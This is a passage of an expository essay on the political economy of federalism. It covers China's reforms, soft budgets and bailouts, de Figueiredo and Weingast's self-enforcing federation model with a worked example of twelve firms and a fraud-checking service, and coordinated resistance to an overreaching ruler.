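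The most important question for the theory is whether the centre could have reversed these reforms. After the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the conservative premier Li Peng tried to bring investment and finance back under central control. The governor of Guangdong refused to cooperate, many other governors followed, and the attempt failed. Montinola and colleagues take this as the best evidence that the reforms had become durable. Recentralising would have shrunk the economy while adding the cost of supporting people who lost their jobs as a result. Some regions had also been "storing wealth in people and in enterprises", where the centre couldn't easily confiscate it.

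But the centre still controlled the army and could appoint and dismiss provincial leaders. In 1994 it replaced the contracts with a system of national, local and shared taxes, and its share of government revenue rose from under a quarter to more than half in a single year. Montinola and colleagues, writing as the change took effect, saw it as a move towards formal fiscal federalism. The change followed hard bargaining with the provinces, but the centre had still redrawn the division of revenue in its own favour, which the last condition is supposed to prevent. The economy nevertheless went on growing quickly.

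Russia also decentralised, with much worse results. Its regional governments forced profitable firms to accept heavy taxes and unprofitable spending, so owners had little to gain from building a good business. The Hoover Institution article attributes this to soft budgets, limits on movement between regions and the lack of any credible division of authority. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese Communist Party could dismiss a provincial leader who ruined local firms, while from the late 1990s the Russian president faced governors whom voters had elected. If that explains the contrast, a strong centre may have disciplined China's provinces more than competition did. Montinola and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that promotion had lost much of its appeal. By the early 1990s many officials in Guangdong preferred to stay where they were, because they had more freedom there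 and earned more.

### Do local politicians want markets?

Even if competition rewards provinces that treat business well, their politicians may care about other rewards. Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman raised this objection in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997). They conclude that "under a range of plausible conditions" federations won't behave as Weingast predicts, and that decentralising further may then make them less efficient (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Market-preserving federalism*).

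A governor's biggest supporters might own the province's only cement works. They can't move the quarry, so they would have a strong reason to spend money on politics. The firms that might come if the governor opened the market aren't there yet and have no votes. Outside investors may not want open markets either, and may ask for a local monopoly as a condition of investing.

Weingast can reply that his theory doesn't require politicians to like markets. In his 2007 survey, he assumes that officials follow their own interests and, among other things, favour policies that bring in revenue. If the governor's budget depends on local taxes, protecting the cement works will cost the governor revenue. Montinola and colleagues add that no single interest group is likely to capture most of the provinces, so some will stay open to business and the rest will be able to see the results, as Binzhou did.

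The argument then depends on where a province's money comes from and whether it has a realistic chance of attracting investment. A remote, poor province may expect to lose the competition for investment whatever it does. Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman showed in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* (2005) that if regions start out unequal enough, competition can make the weaker ones give up on attracting capital, and their officials then prey on the firms that remain. Montinola and colleagues likewise expect the regions least able to compete to put up trade barriers. So competition may discipline mainly the provinces that were already likely to do well.

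### Why a centre finds it hard to refuse a rescue

The hard-budget condition assumes that the centre will let a member fail. In *Hamilton's Paradox* (2006), Rodden found that many centres are unwilling to do so.

Suppose a province can't pay its debts. Cutting its own spending would cost it 6, and defaulting would cost it 10. A default would also cost the centre 5 by frightening lenders away from the whole country, whereas a rescue would cost the centre only 3. The province refuses to cut because it knows the centre will then rescue it. If a default cost the centre only 2, the centre wouldn't rescue the province, and the province, knowing this, would make the cuts.

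How hard it is for the centre to refuse a bailout depends partly on who normally pays for local services. If central grants fund most of a province's schools and hospitals, voters and lenders will blame the centre when those services close. Rodden found that deficits were worst where member governments relied on central grants and could also borrow freely. Brazil's central government had to take over its states' debts several times in the 1980s and 1990s.

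Congress, by contrast, refused to rescue the eight American states that defaulted in the early 1840s. They had some reason to hope for help, since Congress had taken over the states' war debts in 1790. After the refusal, many states wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions. But the federal government gave the states little money at the time, so few people held it responsible for their budgets. A modern central government that funds its members heavily would find it harder to refuse. Economist Writing Every Day warns that states such as California and Illinois may already have an implicit promise of rescue.

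This makes hard budgets more difficult to establish than the list of conditions implies. A constitution can forbid bailouts, but lenders will believe the ban only if they expect the centre to let a member default.

### When competition weakens the centre

Cai and Treisman attacked the theory more directly in *State Corroding Federalism* (2004). They accept that regions compete for mobile capital but argue that regions can also compete by protecting firms from the centre, for example by helping them escape its taxes, courts and regulators. A region that does this attracts firms and bears only part of the damage to the centre.

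In a simplified version with invented numbers, two provinces have ten firms each, and every firm owes the centre 10 in tax. Each firm is worth 4 to its host province. A province can spend 10 to shield its firms through lenient audits and missing records, so that each pays the centre only 5. If only one province does this, five firms move there from the other.

| Provinces that shield | Gain of a province that shields | Gain of a province that does not | Centre's revenue |
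|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 200 |
| One | 50 | 20 | 125 |
| Both | 30 | – | 100 |

Each province does better by shielding, whatever the other does. If both shield, no firm moves, each province is 10 worse off than if neither had started, and the centre loses half its revenue. The centre then has less money for everything it pays for, including the officials who police the common market, so the competition that was supposed to protect markets has weakened the government that keeps them open.

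The Chinese record fits this reading as well as it fits Weingast's. Budgetary revenue fell from 31 per cent of national income in 1978 to 15 per cent in 1992. Local governments liked funds outside the budget partly because they were easier to hide from higher levels of government. Montinola and colleagues count this practice among the protections the reforms had against the centre. Cai and Treisman think it can leave a state too weak to do its job. Both views can be right at different stages, since hiding money protects a province from a predatory centre but also deprives a useful centre of the revenue it needs.

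Defenders of Weingast's view can reply that shielding happens where the division of powers is badly designed. In the United States, federal officials collect federal taxes directly from firms and citizens, so a state has little opportunity to hide a firm from them. Before 1994, China's central government depended largely on local officials to collect its revenue. A reform that year gave it its own national tax administration, which suggests that its leaders had noticed the weakness of relying on local officials. A central government that uses its members' officials, as Germany's did after 1871, avoids having to build its own bureaucracy, but it also gives the members the means to shield firms.

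Competition between members is therefore most likely to support a centre that can collect its own taxes and enforce its own rules. Members then have to attract firms with better roads, fairer courts or lower local taxes, and pay for these themselves. It also helps if members depend on trade with one another. In the early 1990s Sichuan sent about three million workers a year to other provinces, and the money they sent home made up about a tenth of farmers' net income. Such a province has a strong interest in a centre that can stop other provinces from closing their borders. Competition is more likely to erode a centre that depends on its members for money and information, especially if members expect it to rescue them and the weaker ones can't attract business by governing well.

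### Agents that trade across platforms

Suppose AI agents trade on several competing platforms under a charter that binds all the platforms. On this view, the platforms and the agents' owners will support a centre that keeps trade between platforms open and leaves each platform to write its own rules. The shared protocols that already connect agents from different makers are a possible starting point for this. An agent can move its business in seconds, so a platform that cheats its users should lose them quickly. But an agent's record of good dealing on one platform is harder to move, like a factory, so the platform can exploit the agent unless the charter makes the record valid everywhere. If the centre compensates platforms for fraud that they failed to stop, they will check agents less carefully. If it learns about breaches only from the platforms, some will probably hide breaches to attract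 agents, and the others will have to follow or lose business. On this view, such a charter will therefore hold up best where the centre can inspect transactions itself and lets badly run platforms fail.

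## The view that a federation lasts only if its rules pay everyone to obey

In Riker's account, politicians wanted safety, and in Weingast's they wanted an open market. Game theorists work out when the rules for providing a benefit can be self-enforcing, whatever that benefit is.

In a 1997 draft, de Figueiredo and Weingast set out a model of this kind that deals with free-riding members and an overreaching centre together. The algebra below follows that draft. Their 2005 article covers the same trade-offs between the goods a centre provides, the penalties it can impose and what a member loses by leaving.

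### How many can cooperate without a centre

The model starts with the public goods problem. Contributing costs a member 1 in each period. Each unit contributed produces a total benefit of t, shared equally among the n members, where t is between 1 and n. The discount factor, d, can also stand for the chance that the arrangement survives into the next period.

In the example of the twelve firms with purchasing agents, t was high, at 3, because each $1,000 fee prevented $3,000 of fraud. Suppose instead that each fee prevents only $1,200 of fraud, so t is 1.2, and that d is 0.75. A firm would have to be very impatient to discount next month's money that much, but the figure is reasonable if the arrangement has a one-in-four chance of ending each month.

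If all twelve firms pay, each gains $200 a month. A firm that skips its fee saves $1,000 and loses only $100, its twelfth of the $1,200 the fee would have produced, so it is $900 better off that month. Under a permanent trigger strategy, the others then stop paying for good, and the firm loses $200 in every later month. At a discount factor of 0.75, those losses are worth $600 today, less than the $900 gain, so cheating pays.

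In general, a member keeps contributing as long as (t − 1)/(1 − d) is at least t(n − 1)/n. The left side is the value of cooperating forever, and the right side is what a cheat gets in the one month before the others stop. If td is below 1, the largest group that can cooperate has t(1 − d)/(1 − td) members. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.1, or three. In a group of three, a firm that skips its fee gives up $400 of its own benefit but still comes out $600 ahead, which is exactly what it would lose later. With a fourth firm, the gain from cheating rises to $700 and cooperation collapses.

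A group of any size can cooperate if td is 1 or more. A cheat can't save more than its whole fee, however large the group, and when t is 1.5 the future cooperation it would lose is worth $1,500.

De Figueiredo and Weingast use a punishment that never ends once triggered, because it is the harshest one that players would have reason to carry out. If cooperation fails under that threat, it will also fail under a milder one.

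### What a centre has to be paid

Now the members hand their contributions to a centre. At the start of each period, each member chooses to pay, skip its payment or leave for good. Each skipped payment is detected with probability q, and everyone sees those that are detected. The centre then decides whom to fine and how much of each contribution to spend on the members. If it spends x of each contribution, every member gets a benefit of tx, and the centre keeps the remaining 1 − x.

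A member that skips its payment saves 1 and risks a fine of f with probability q, so members pay if qf is at least 1. If the service for the twelve firms catches a quarter of cheats, the fine has to be at least four times the fee, or $4,000. The expected fine has to match the whole fee because the model ignores the small part of its own fee that a cheat would have got back if it had paid. A member stays in the federation if tx is at least 1, so the centre has to spend at least 1/t of each contribution.

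The centre also has to prefer honesty. An honest centre keeps 1 − x from each member every period, which is worth (1 − x)/(1 − d) in total. A dishonest centre takes the whole contribution once and then gets nothing, because the members leave. Honesty is at least as good for the centre as long as x is no more than d.

Suppose the service stops fraud better than the firms did, because one check on a supplier can serve all twelve, and this raises t to 1.5. It must then spend between 0.67 and 0.75 of each fee. At 0.75, it spends $750 per firm and prevents $1,125 of fraud, which leaves each firm $125 ahead. It keeps $250 a month, which is worth $1,000 in total at this discount factor, the same as taking one month's fee and closing. If the firms insisted that it spend $800, it would keep $200 a month, worth $800, and would rather take the $1,000 and close.

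The firms therefore have to let the service keep a good profit, because it loses that profit if it cheats them. A more patient service needs less profit, and with a discount factor of 0.95, $50 of each fee would be enough.

### Why the charter picks the top of the range

Any division of the gains within the range can last, including one that leaves the firms with none. Results of this kind, called folk theorems, show that many divisions are stable when the parties value the future enough, but the theory alone can't predict which one they will reach. If the service spends only $667 of each fee and every firm expects the others to accept this, a firm that leaves in protest changes little because the service loses only one customer.

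A charter lets the members agree on a figure, x, below which they will all leave. In the model, they choose it by majority vote before the federation starts. A member's gain is tx − 1, which rises with x, so every member wants the highest x that still keeps the centre honest, and they all vote for x = d. The written figure then works as a focal point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. In their published article, de Figueiredo and Weingast treat this as a main function of federal constitutions. This is harder to achieve when the centre cheats only some of the members.

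Choosing the top of the range also increases the total gain, because only the money the centre spends produces any benefit. The firm and the service together gain $375 a month for each fee at the top of the range and $333 at the bottom. They would gain $500 if the service could operate without keeping any of the money for itself.

### When a centre is worth having

The centre's range exists only if 1/t is no more than d, or equivalently if td is at least 1. A group of any size can cooperate without a centre under the same condition. So if a centre is no more productive than the members, and everybody can see who has paid, the centre is sustainable only where the members don't need it. They would also do better without it, since each would gain t − 1 instead of td − 1.

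This narrows de Figueiredo and Weingast's conclusion that members need a centralised solution when they can't sustain cooperation by themselves. Where td is below 1, a centre with the same t would take the money for itself. The table gives the results for the twelve firms, with a discount factor of 0.75 throughout.

| Fraud prevented per $1,000 spent | Cheats who come to light | Each firm's monthly gain without a centre | Each firm's monthly gain with a centre |
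|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | All | None | None |
| $1,500 | All | $500 | $125 |
| $1,500 | A quarter | None | $125 |

In the last row, a firm that skips its fee saves $875 after allowing for its own share of the lost benefit. It has a one-in-four chance of losing cooperation worth $1,500, an expected loss of only $375, so the threat doesn't deter it. Raising a fine can make up for poor detection, but the loss of future cooperation can't exceed what that cooperation was worth.

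The case for a centre therefore depends on members knowing too little about one another or on the centre raising productivity. De Figueiredo and Weingast mention the second reason in a footnote, saying that a central government is often more efficient at certain tasks. The first reason assumes that members can see exactly how much the centre spends. This may be realistic for twelve firms, since auditing one service is easier than watching eleven competitors.

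Patience could be another reason, although the model gives everyone the same discount factor. Once there is a centre, members pay to avoid this month's fine, so only the centre's patience affects whether the arrangement lasts. A service with a discount factor of 0.9 could organise firms that care only about this month, even with t at 1.2.

### The temptation to fine everybody

In the model the centre keeps the fines, so it has an incentive to fine every member, guilty or not. Members defend themselves by refusing to pay as soon as it fines anyone who has not been exposed as a cheat. This defence works only if everyone can see who has been caught, because a centre that kept its evidence secret could fine anyone it liked.

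Even with public evidence, the service in the example would earn more by cheating than by staying honest, however the fees are divided. Suppose it holds a deposit from each firm that covers a $4,000 fine. It can fine all twelve firms on one day, take that month's fees as well, and collect $5,000 per firm before they leave. If it stayed in business and spent nothing on fraud checks, all the fees it would ever collect from a firm would be worth only $4,000.

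The proof in the 1997 draft compares honest service with taking the fees but leaves out this extra temptation, though De Figueiredo and Weingast say in their conclusion that in a more general model, stronger enforcement powers could tempt the centre to impose unfair fines. The problem shrinks if the centre is patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, a service that keeps $250 of each fee has a business worth $5,000 per firm, just matching the gain from robbing each one. If the service is less patient, the firms need to make sure it gains nothing from a false charge. For example, an outside arbitrator could hold the deposits and pay the fines to defrauded firms.

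### What happens when leaving is expensive

An exit cost is what a member loses by leaving, on top of the benefits of membership. For a province, the main example is the force it expects the centre to use against it. De Figueiredo and Weingast assume that the departing member in effect pays this cost, c, to the centre, as a province might pay the centre not to go to war.

An exit cost c makes cheating more attractive to the centre, which can take the whole contribution now and collect c from each member that leaves next period. Cheating is then worth 1 + dc instead of 1, so the most that a charter can make the centre spend falls from d to 1 − (1 − d)(1 + dc). For the twelve firms, an exit cost of $400 lowers this maximum from $750 to $675 of each fee and cuts a firm's monthly gain from $125 to $12.50. At an exit cost of about $444 the gain disappears, and firms that foresee this won't join.

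The bottom of the range also falls, to (1 − c(1 − d))/t. A firm that would have to pay $400 to leave will put up with losing $100 a month, because at this discount factor losing $100 a month forever is equivalent to losing $400 now. An exit cost therefore weakens the best charter the firms could write and leaves them much worse off without one.

The top of the range depends on whether the centre receives what a member loses by leaving. If the centre receives nothing, as in a stalemated civil war, the top goes back to d. So if a firm that leaves has to spend $400 on its own fraud checks, the other firms can still hold the service to $750. If it instead forfeits a $400 deposit that the service keeps, they can't.

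The centre can also offer less to members who would find it hard to leave, so within the same federation one firm might gain $125 a month and another $12.50. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that small states such as Montana and Rhode Island may contribute proportionally more to the centre's share than California and New York. In this model, the vulnerable gain least from joining and are the first to refuse, whereas in Rector's account vulnerable states joined federations to get some control over stronger partners.

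### Who should design the centre

The powers that make a centre useful, such as command of the state militias, often also make leaving harder. In the model, the members vote on how much power to give the centre. Each extra bit of power raises t by less than the last and the exit cost by more.

The firms might choose among the charters below, each adding a power to the one above it. The figures are invented. The cost of leaving is what the service could charge a departing firm, for example to hand back its records.

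| What the service may do | Fraud prevented per $1,000 spent | Cost of leaving | Firm's monthly gain | Service's monthly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check suppliers | $1,500 | $0 | $125 | $250 |
| See all the firms' orders | $1,600 | $100 | $170 | $269 |
| Keep their purchasing records | $1,660 | $300 | $152 | $306 |
| Make their payments | $1,680 | $600 | $71 | $363 |
| Run their accounts | $1,690 | $1,000 | –$49 | – |

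The firms would choose the second charter, because under the third they would lose more from their weaker bargaining position than they would gain from better fraud detection. The service would choose the fourth. Its profit depends only on the cost of leaving, so it wants as much power as the firms will accept, and they would refuse to join under the fifth.

If the firms have different exit costs, those with the highest want the weakest centre, and majority voting produces the charter that the middle firm prefers. If every firm is to join, the centre can be no stronger than the firm with the highest exit cost will accept.

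De Figueiredo and Weingast call a federation bottom-up if its members design it and top-down if the centre does. They conclude that under a top-down design the centre does at least as well but the parties as a whole do worse. In the table, the firm and the service together gain $439 under the firms' choice and $434 under the service's. They would gain $458 under the third charter, but the firms reject it because the extra gain goes to the service. A centre that could push the firms as far as the third charter and no further would leave the parties as a whole better off than under the firms' choice, so the conclusion about the total doesn't hold in every case.

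Even a centre that writes the rules alone can't keep everything for itself, because the provinces it sets up have interests of their own and can refuse to cooperate, as Guangdong did in 1989.

Under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, a state that refused Congress money faced an expected fine of zero, and many states refused. Federalists repeatedly proposed letting Congress raise its own taxes, but their opponents blocked them because the Articles set no clear limit on how far such a power would reach. De Figueiredo and Weingast read this as a choice between no taxing power and an unlimited one, like the first and last rows of the table. The constitution of 1787 made a middle option possible by adding a power to tax together with limits on the national government.

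### The case for making it hard to leave

According to this model, members who fear the centre should make sure they can leave easily. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, argues by contrast that if members do better in a thriving union than outside it, they should agree to make leaving as hard as possible.

In her model, the centre is one government among the others, and each is tempted to hold back a little of what it owes. None can observe exactly how far the others comply, only an imperfect sign of it. When that sign is bad enough, they all retaliate by complying less for a while. Bad luck can make ordinary behaviour look worse than it was and set off undeserved retaliation. Very small breaches are almost impossible to notice, so some cheating always remains, however severe the punishment. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, by contrast, the members either all pay or all cheat.

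Because retaliation hurts everyone, members are most likely to leave when it starts. Suppose, with invented figures, that membership is worth $2,000 to a firm in normal times but only $1,200 at the start of a round of retaliation. If the members agreed to retaliate more gently, the $1,200 would rise to $1,400 at best, but there would be more cheating and the $2,000 would fall to $1,700.

| What leaving is worth | What happens | What a firm ends up with |
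|---|---|---|
| Less than $1,200 | Union with full retaliation | $2,000 |
| $1,200 to $1,400 | Union with gentler retaliation and more cheating | Between $1,700 and $2,000 |
| $1,400 to $2,000 | No stable union | Between $1,400 and $2,000 |
| More than $2,000 | No union | More than $2,000 |

A fairly good alternative thus makes every firm poorer. Each would prefer the $2,000 union to the $1,500 available outside, but each knows the others will leave as soon as retaliation begins, so they can't credibly threaten to retaliate and can't deter cheating. Bednar suggests that a constitutional ban on secession may help if it makes members expect the others to punish anyone who tries to leave.

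The disagreement comes from what each model leaves out. Bednar's model has no centre that profits when members cannot leave. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, innocent members lose nothing when the centre fines a member for cheating, so punishment gives them no reason to leave. Which advice is better depends on whether members have more to fear from the centre or from other members leaving.

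The twelve firms could partly satisfy both by requiring any firm that leaves to pay a fee to an outsider. The fee would discourage firms from walking out during a dispute, and it wouldn't give the service a reason to provoke them. But the service could still exploit firms that can't afford the fee, unless the firms kept their agreement to leave together if it spent too little.

### Russia

Russia is the main modern case scholars have applied the model to. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that when the Russian centre is too strong, it can extract more from the regions, and the regions lose their benefit from staying in the federation. They also see strong parallels with the United States under the Articles of Confederation.

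These problems look like opposites, since the American centre was too weak, but de Figueiredo and Weingast explain in the 1997 draft how Russia could have both. The new state inherited few believable limits on what it could do to the regions, and the regions had not agreed on what those limits should be. But Moscow was short of money, and many regions took considerable independence without asking. Moscow accepted most of this as long as they didn't declare themselves sovereign, as Chechnya did.

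In the model, 1990s Russia is a federation without a figure in its charter that the members will defend together. All sides would have gained from a clearer division of powers, but they disagreed about who should get most of the gain. Moscow negotiated with the regions one at a time, which stopped them from forming a common front. De Figueiredo and Weingast read the assault on Chechnya as an attempt to keep secession hard. If Chechnya had left without a fight, other regions would have concluded that they could leave easily and demanded better terms.

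This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it doesn't test the model. Nobody has measured Russia's t, d or c. Almost any failing federation will fit the model, since trouble can come from a centre that is too strong, too weak or both.

The model also predicts that regions that can leave more easily should get better terms, yet Tatarstan, which is surrounded by Russian territory, got some of the best. Its voters backed sovereignty in 1992, and a 1994 treaty with Moscow let it keep more of its taxes than ordinary regions could. A defender of the model can answer that the difficulty of leaving depended on whether people expected Moscow to use force, which seemed unlikely before Russian troops entered Chechnya at the end of that year. That may be right, but it means estimating the difficulty from what politicians believed at the time, and it is easy to choose the estimate that fits the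 outcome.

After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, Moscow took back many of the regions' powers, and in 2004 it ended the direct election of governors for some years. The regions still stayed. The model predicts this if leaving had become very hard, since members will then accept a bad bargain. But this means a federation can last without its members gaining anything from it, so survival is poor evidence that the rules are good for them. A better test would compare regions that differ mainly in how hard it would be for them to leave, and would estimate that difficulty before anyone looks at the terms they got.

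## How members unite against a centre that oversteps

Members of a federation can agree to leave together if the centre keeps more of their money than the charter allows. That threat works best against a centre that cheats everybody. A shrewder centre cheats only some members and shares the proceeds with the rest, who must then decide whether to give up their share and take a risk to help the members who were cheated.

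*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler first chooses whether to wrong a group, and the groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

### A ruler and two groups

The service that checks suppliers for the twelve firms can stand in for the ruler. Suppose, with invented figures, that six of the firms are manufacturers and six are retailers. When the service charges fairly, it makes $3,000 a month and each firm gains $1,000. It could instead add $400 to every manufacturer's fee and use part of the money to give each retailer a $100 discount. It could also overcharge all twelve. A firm can resist by withholding its fee and delaying its orders, which costs it $100. If both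 groups resist, the service has to undo the change and earns nothing that month.

| What happens | Service | Each manufacturer | Each retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair fees | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Manufacturers overcharged, nobody resists | $4,800 | $600 | $1,100 |
| Manufacturers overcharged, only they resist | $4,800 | $500 | $1,100 |
| Everyone overcharged, nobody resists | $7,800 | $600 | $600 |
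| Everyone overcharged, only manufacturers resist | $7,800 | $500 | $600 |
| Anyone overcharged, both groups resist | $0 | $900 | $900 |

If the service overcharges everyone, each group wants to resist if it expects the other to, because it would end up with $900 instead of $600. A group that expects to resist alone will not resist, and will save the $100. It is therefore stable for both groups to resist or for neither to, and the payoffs don't determine which will happen.

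If the service overcharges only the manufacturers, the retailers do better by staying quiet whatever the manufacturers do. The manufacturers know this and don't waste $100 on a protest. So if the game is played once, the service can always find somebody to overcharge.

The firms deal with the service every month, though, so the retailers might help now to get help later. Suppose the two groups have an understanding that both will resist any overcharge. If one group ever stands aside, neither will help the other again, and the service will overcharge one of them each month. Standing aside gains a retailer $200 this month, but at a discount factor of 0.75 it is still a mistake if the retailers expect to be overcharged more than one month in three afterwards. If they expect the service to keep favouring them, they will stand aside, and the service can encourage that belief by never overcharging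 them.

The repeated game therefore has several stable outcomes. The service may exploit the manufacturers for years with the retailers' support, or exploit the retailers with the manufacturers' support. It may exploit both because neither group trusts the other to resist. Or it may charge fairly because it expects both to resist. Repetition makes fair fees possible but doesn't guarantee them, and Weingast thinks groups in such unequal positions will find it hard to coordinate by themselves.

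The firms need the service even while they resist it, because it catches the cheats among them. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, describes elites who likewise have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors.

### What a clear charter adds

Before the firms can resist together, they have to agree on what counts as an abuse. The manufacturers may see the extra $400 as theft, while the retailers think it fair because manufacturers have more suppliers to check. A charter that sets the same fee for everyone, or a fixed fee per supplier, settles this in advance. The figures in the table stay the same, but the written limit works as a focal point, so each group can better predict when the other will act, as can the service.

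Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had weakened his Whig opponents with the help of the rival Tories. His brother James II then turned on the Tories, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king must not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises. The model suggests this is because each group has just learned that it could be the next victim.

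A ruler may even want his supporters to be able to act together. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler needs a court or council where his supporters can judge him together. Without one, he could cheat them one at a time, and supporters who know this have little reason to fight for him.

*Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2006) tested the basic game in the laboratory with a leader and two responders. In some versions, the responders could send each other non-binding messages about whether they meant to resist. Leaders left both responders alone only 7 per cent of the time without messages, and 25 to 37 per cent of the time with them, depending on whether the responders talked before or after the leader's choice. If people cared only about their own payoffs,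 talk should have made no difference. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) found that repeating the game was far from enough to deter leaders and that communication was critical.

These results support the idea that resistance is a coordination problem. But the help came from live talk, not from a text written in advance. Experimenters have since begun to test such texts on AI agents. In the first experiment, most leaders still wronged somebody even when the responders could talk.

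### Lower stakes and room to adapt

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, set out a theory of why some survive, and Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises its conditions for survival. People must broadly agree on where the limits lie, which is the purpose of the focal point. The constitution must also limit what governments can do, so that losing power is bearable, and it must be able to adapt to shocks such as new technology or a changing population.

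To see why limits matter, suppose the manufacturers and retailers vote on who runs the service, and the winners set the fees. With no cap on fees, a winning firm gains $1,700 a month, a losing firm gains $300, and a firm that leaves gains $500. The losers will stay if they expect to win some later votes, but they will leave if they fear the winners will never give up control. With a cap that narrows the gains to $1,200 and $800, they will stay even if they expect to lose every vote.

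The cap also stops a majority from getting what it voted for. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, accept this as a basic trade-off but argue that supporters of majority rule should welcome such limits when they protect groups able to wreck the constitution.

It can be hard to adapt the limits on the centre while keeping members agreed on them, since a rule precise enough for everyone to recognise a breach may soon be out of date. The Articles of Confederation could be amended only if every state agreed, so when Congress asked for a 5 per cent duty on imports in 1781, Rhode Island alone effectively blocked it (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010, *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*). The constitution of 1787 was easier to amend. It also lowered the stakes for the states by limiting their ability to threaten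 one another militarily and by protecting their territory against separatists.

Slavery was the main exception, and Weingast's research on it suggests that written limits can be too weak. *Institutions and Political Commitment* (Weingast, 2002) lists the constitutional clauses that protected slaveholders. One counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, and another kept Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Weingast concludes that even together these clauses could not have stopped an antislavery majority. An informal practice of keeping the numbers of free and slave states equal reassured the South, because it gave each side a veto in the Senate. The numbers were first equal in 1796, at eight states each, and Congress then admitted states in pairs until 1850.

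In the 1850s, Congress failed to extend the practice of balancing slave and free states to new territory. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but he could not bind the next president, and eleven states seceded. On this account, votes in the Senate protected the bargain over slavery better than its text did. *Guarding the Guardians*, a theoretical paper, similarly argues that sharing power makes limits on any government credible because it gives more people a reason to defend the existing order.

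The case also shows that if a constitution can only be stable by protecting whoever could wreck it, it may have to protect people with a terrible cause. Here, enslaved people suffered for the sake of that stability.

### Politicians who need votes at both levels

Filippov and colleagues accept that rules need incentives behind them but doubt that a bargain among the members can supply enough. One reason is that members always have something to divide. If three groups of firms share a saving of $300 equally, each gets $100, but two of them could vote to take $150 each. The group left out could then offer one of them $200 to switch sides. For any division, including the one written in the charter, some majority would gain by changing it.

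They therefore want designers to give the rules that shape elections and parties as much attention as the clauses on taxes, secession and the division of powers, or the design of the courts and the presidency. Election and party rules determine what politicians gain by quarrelling. A governor whose party competes across the whole country needs it to stay popular in other states, and may hope to be president. A member of the national legislature needs the party's local organisers at the next election. Both have reasons to settle a dispute between levels of government quietly, even if their own voters would enjoy a fight. The United States has about half a million elected offices, so an ambitious politician usually starts in a low one and depends on colleagues at other levels.

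In Western Australia, politicians with careers in a national party were less keen on secession than the people who elected them. In 1933 about two-thirds of the state's voters chose to secede from Australia. On the same day they voted out the state government that had called the referendum and elected Labor, which belonged to a national party and opposed secession. The new government sent a petition for secession to London, as the vote required, but did little to press it, and the British Parliament declined to act.

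The twelve firms have no elections, but they could staff the service with employees on loan who expect to return to the firms. An official who hopes for a promotion at a retailer and might later work for a manufacturer has some reason to be fair to both. But an official who expects to return to one particular firm has a reason to favour it.

### Several imperfect safeguards

Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, traces instability to the structure of a federation itself. Differences between regions, which many scholars blame, are a common reason for choosing a federation, and French- and German-speaking Swiss govern themselves together despite theirs. In Bednar's 1997 model, as in a later one about leaving a union, the centre is one government among the others. In the 1997 model, all the governments want the same things.

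Suppose a federation has thirteen governments, a centre and twelve members. Each can gain $1,000 a month by neglecting its duties, while each one that does its duties adds $200 a month to the income of every government, including itself. If all of them comply, each gets $2,600. If one neglects its duties while the others comply, it gets $3,400, and if they all neglect their duties, each gets $1,000. So each government is tempted to cheat even though all thirteen are identical.

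If everyone can see who cheated, a mild punishment is enough. The cheat gains $800, but one month in which nobody complies costs it $1,600, worth $1,200 today at a discount factor of 0.75. If cheating is hard to observe, the punishment has to last longer. For example, if cheating raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, a month of punishment costs the cheat at most $600 on average, which is less than the $800 gain. A longer punishment also does more harm when bad luck rather than cheating triggers it.

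In Bednar's model, instability comes from combining separate decisions with poor information about them. With full information, the same structure can be stable, so the subtitle's description of federations as "unstable by design" goes further than the model does.

Because retaliation is so crude, a federation needs milder safeguards that can act first. Bednar (2007), in *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism*, names the division of power within government, the courts, and political parties that link the levels of government. Each is flawed. For example, judges may favour the centre that appointed them, and a popular leader may dominate the party. But if each safeguard missed 40 per cent of breaches, and they failed independently, only about 6 per cent would get past all three. The argument depends heavily on that independence, and in practice the safeguards often fail together, because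 a president who controls the party may also control the legislature and choose the judges.

A mild safeguard also does less damage when it is used by mistake. A legislature can rewrite a law that a court has wrongly struck down, but a trade war between provinces is harder to undo. Mild safeguards therefore let governments test the limits of their powers and sometimes change them. In the 1930s, the US Supreme Court blocked several of Franklin Roosevelt's programmes for exceeding the national government's powers. He won re-election by a landslide in 1936, and the next year the court began to uphold such programmes. But when he asked for the power to appoint extra justices, a Senate controlled by his own party refused.

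### Loyalty to the union

Riker suggested that a stable federation might depend most on people transferring their loyalty from their region to the union. This sounds reasonable, since people who want the union to work are less likely to damage it. In 1997 Bednar objected that nobody had explained what creates or destroys this loyalty. James Madison had similarly complained that the Articles of Confederation rested on a "mistaken confidence" in the good faith and honour of the state legislatures.

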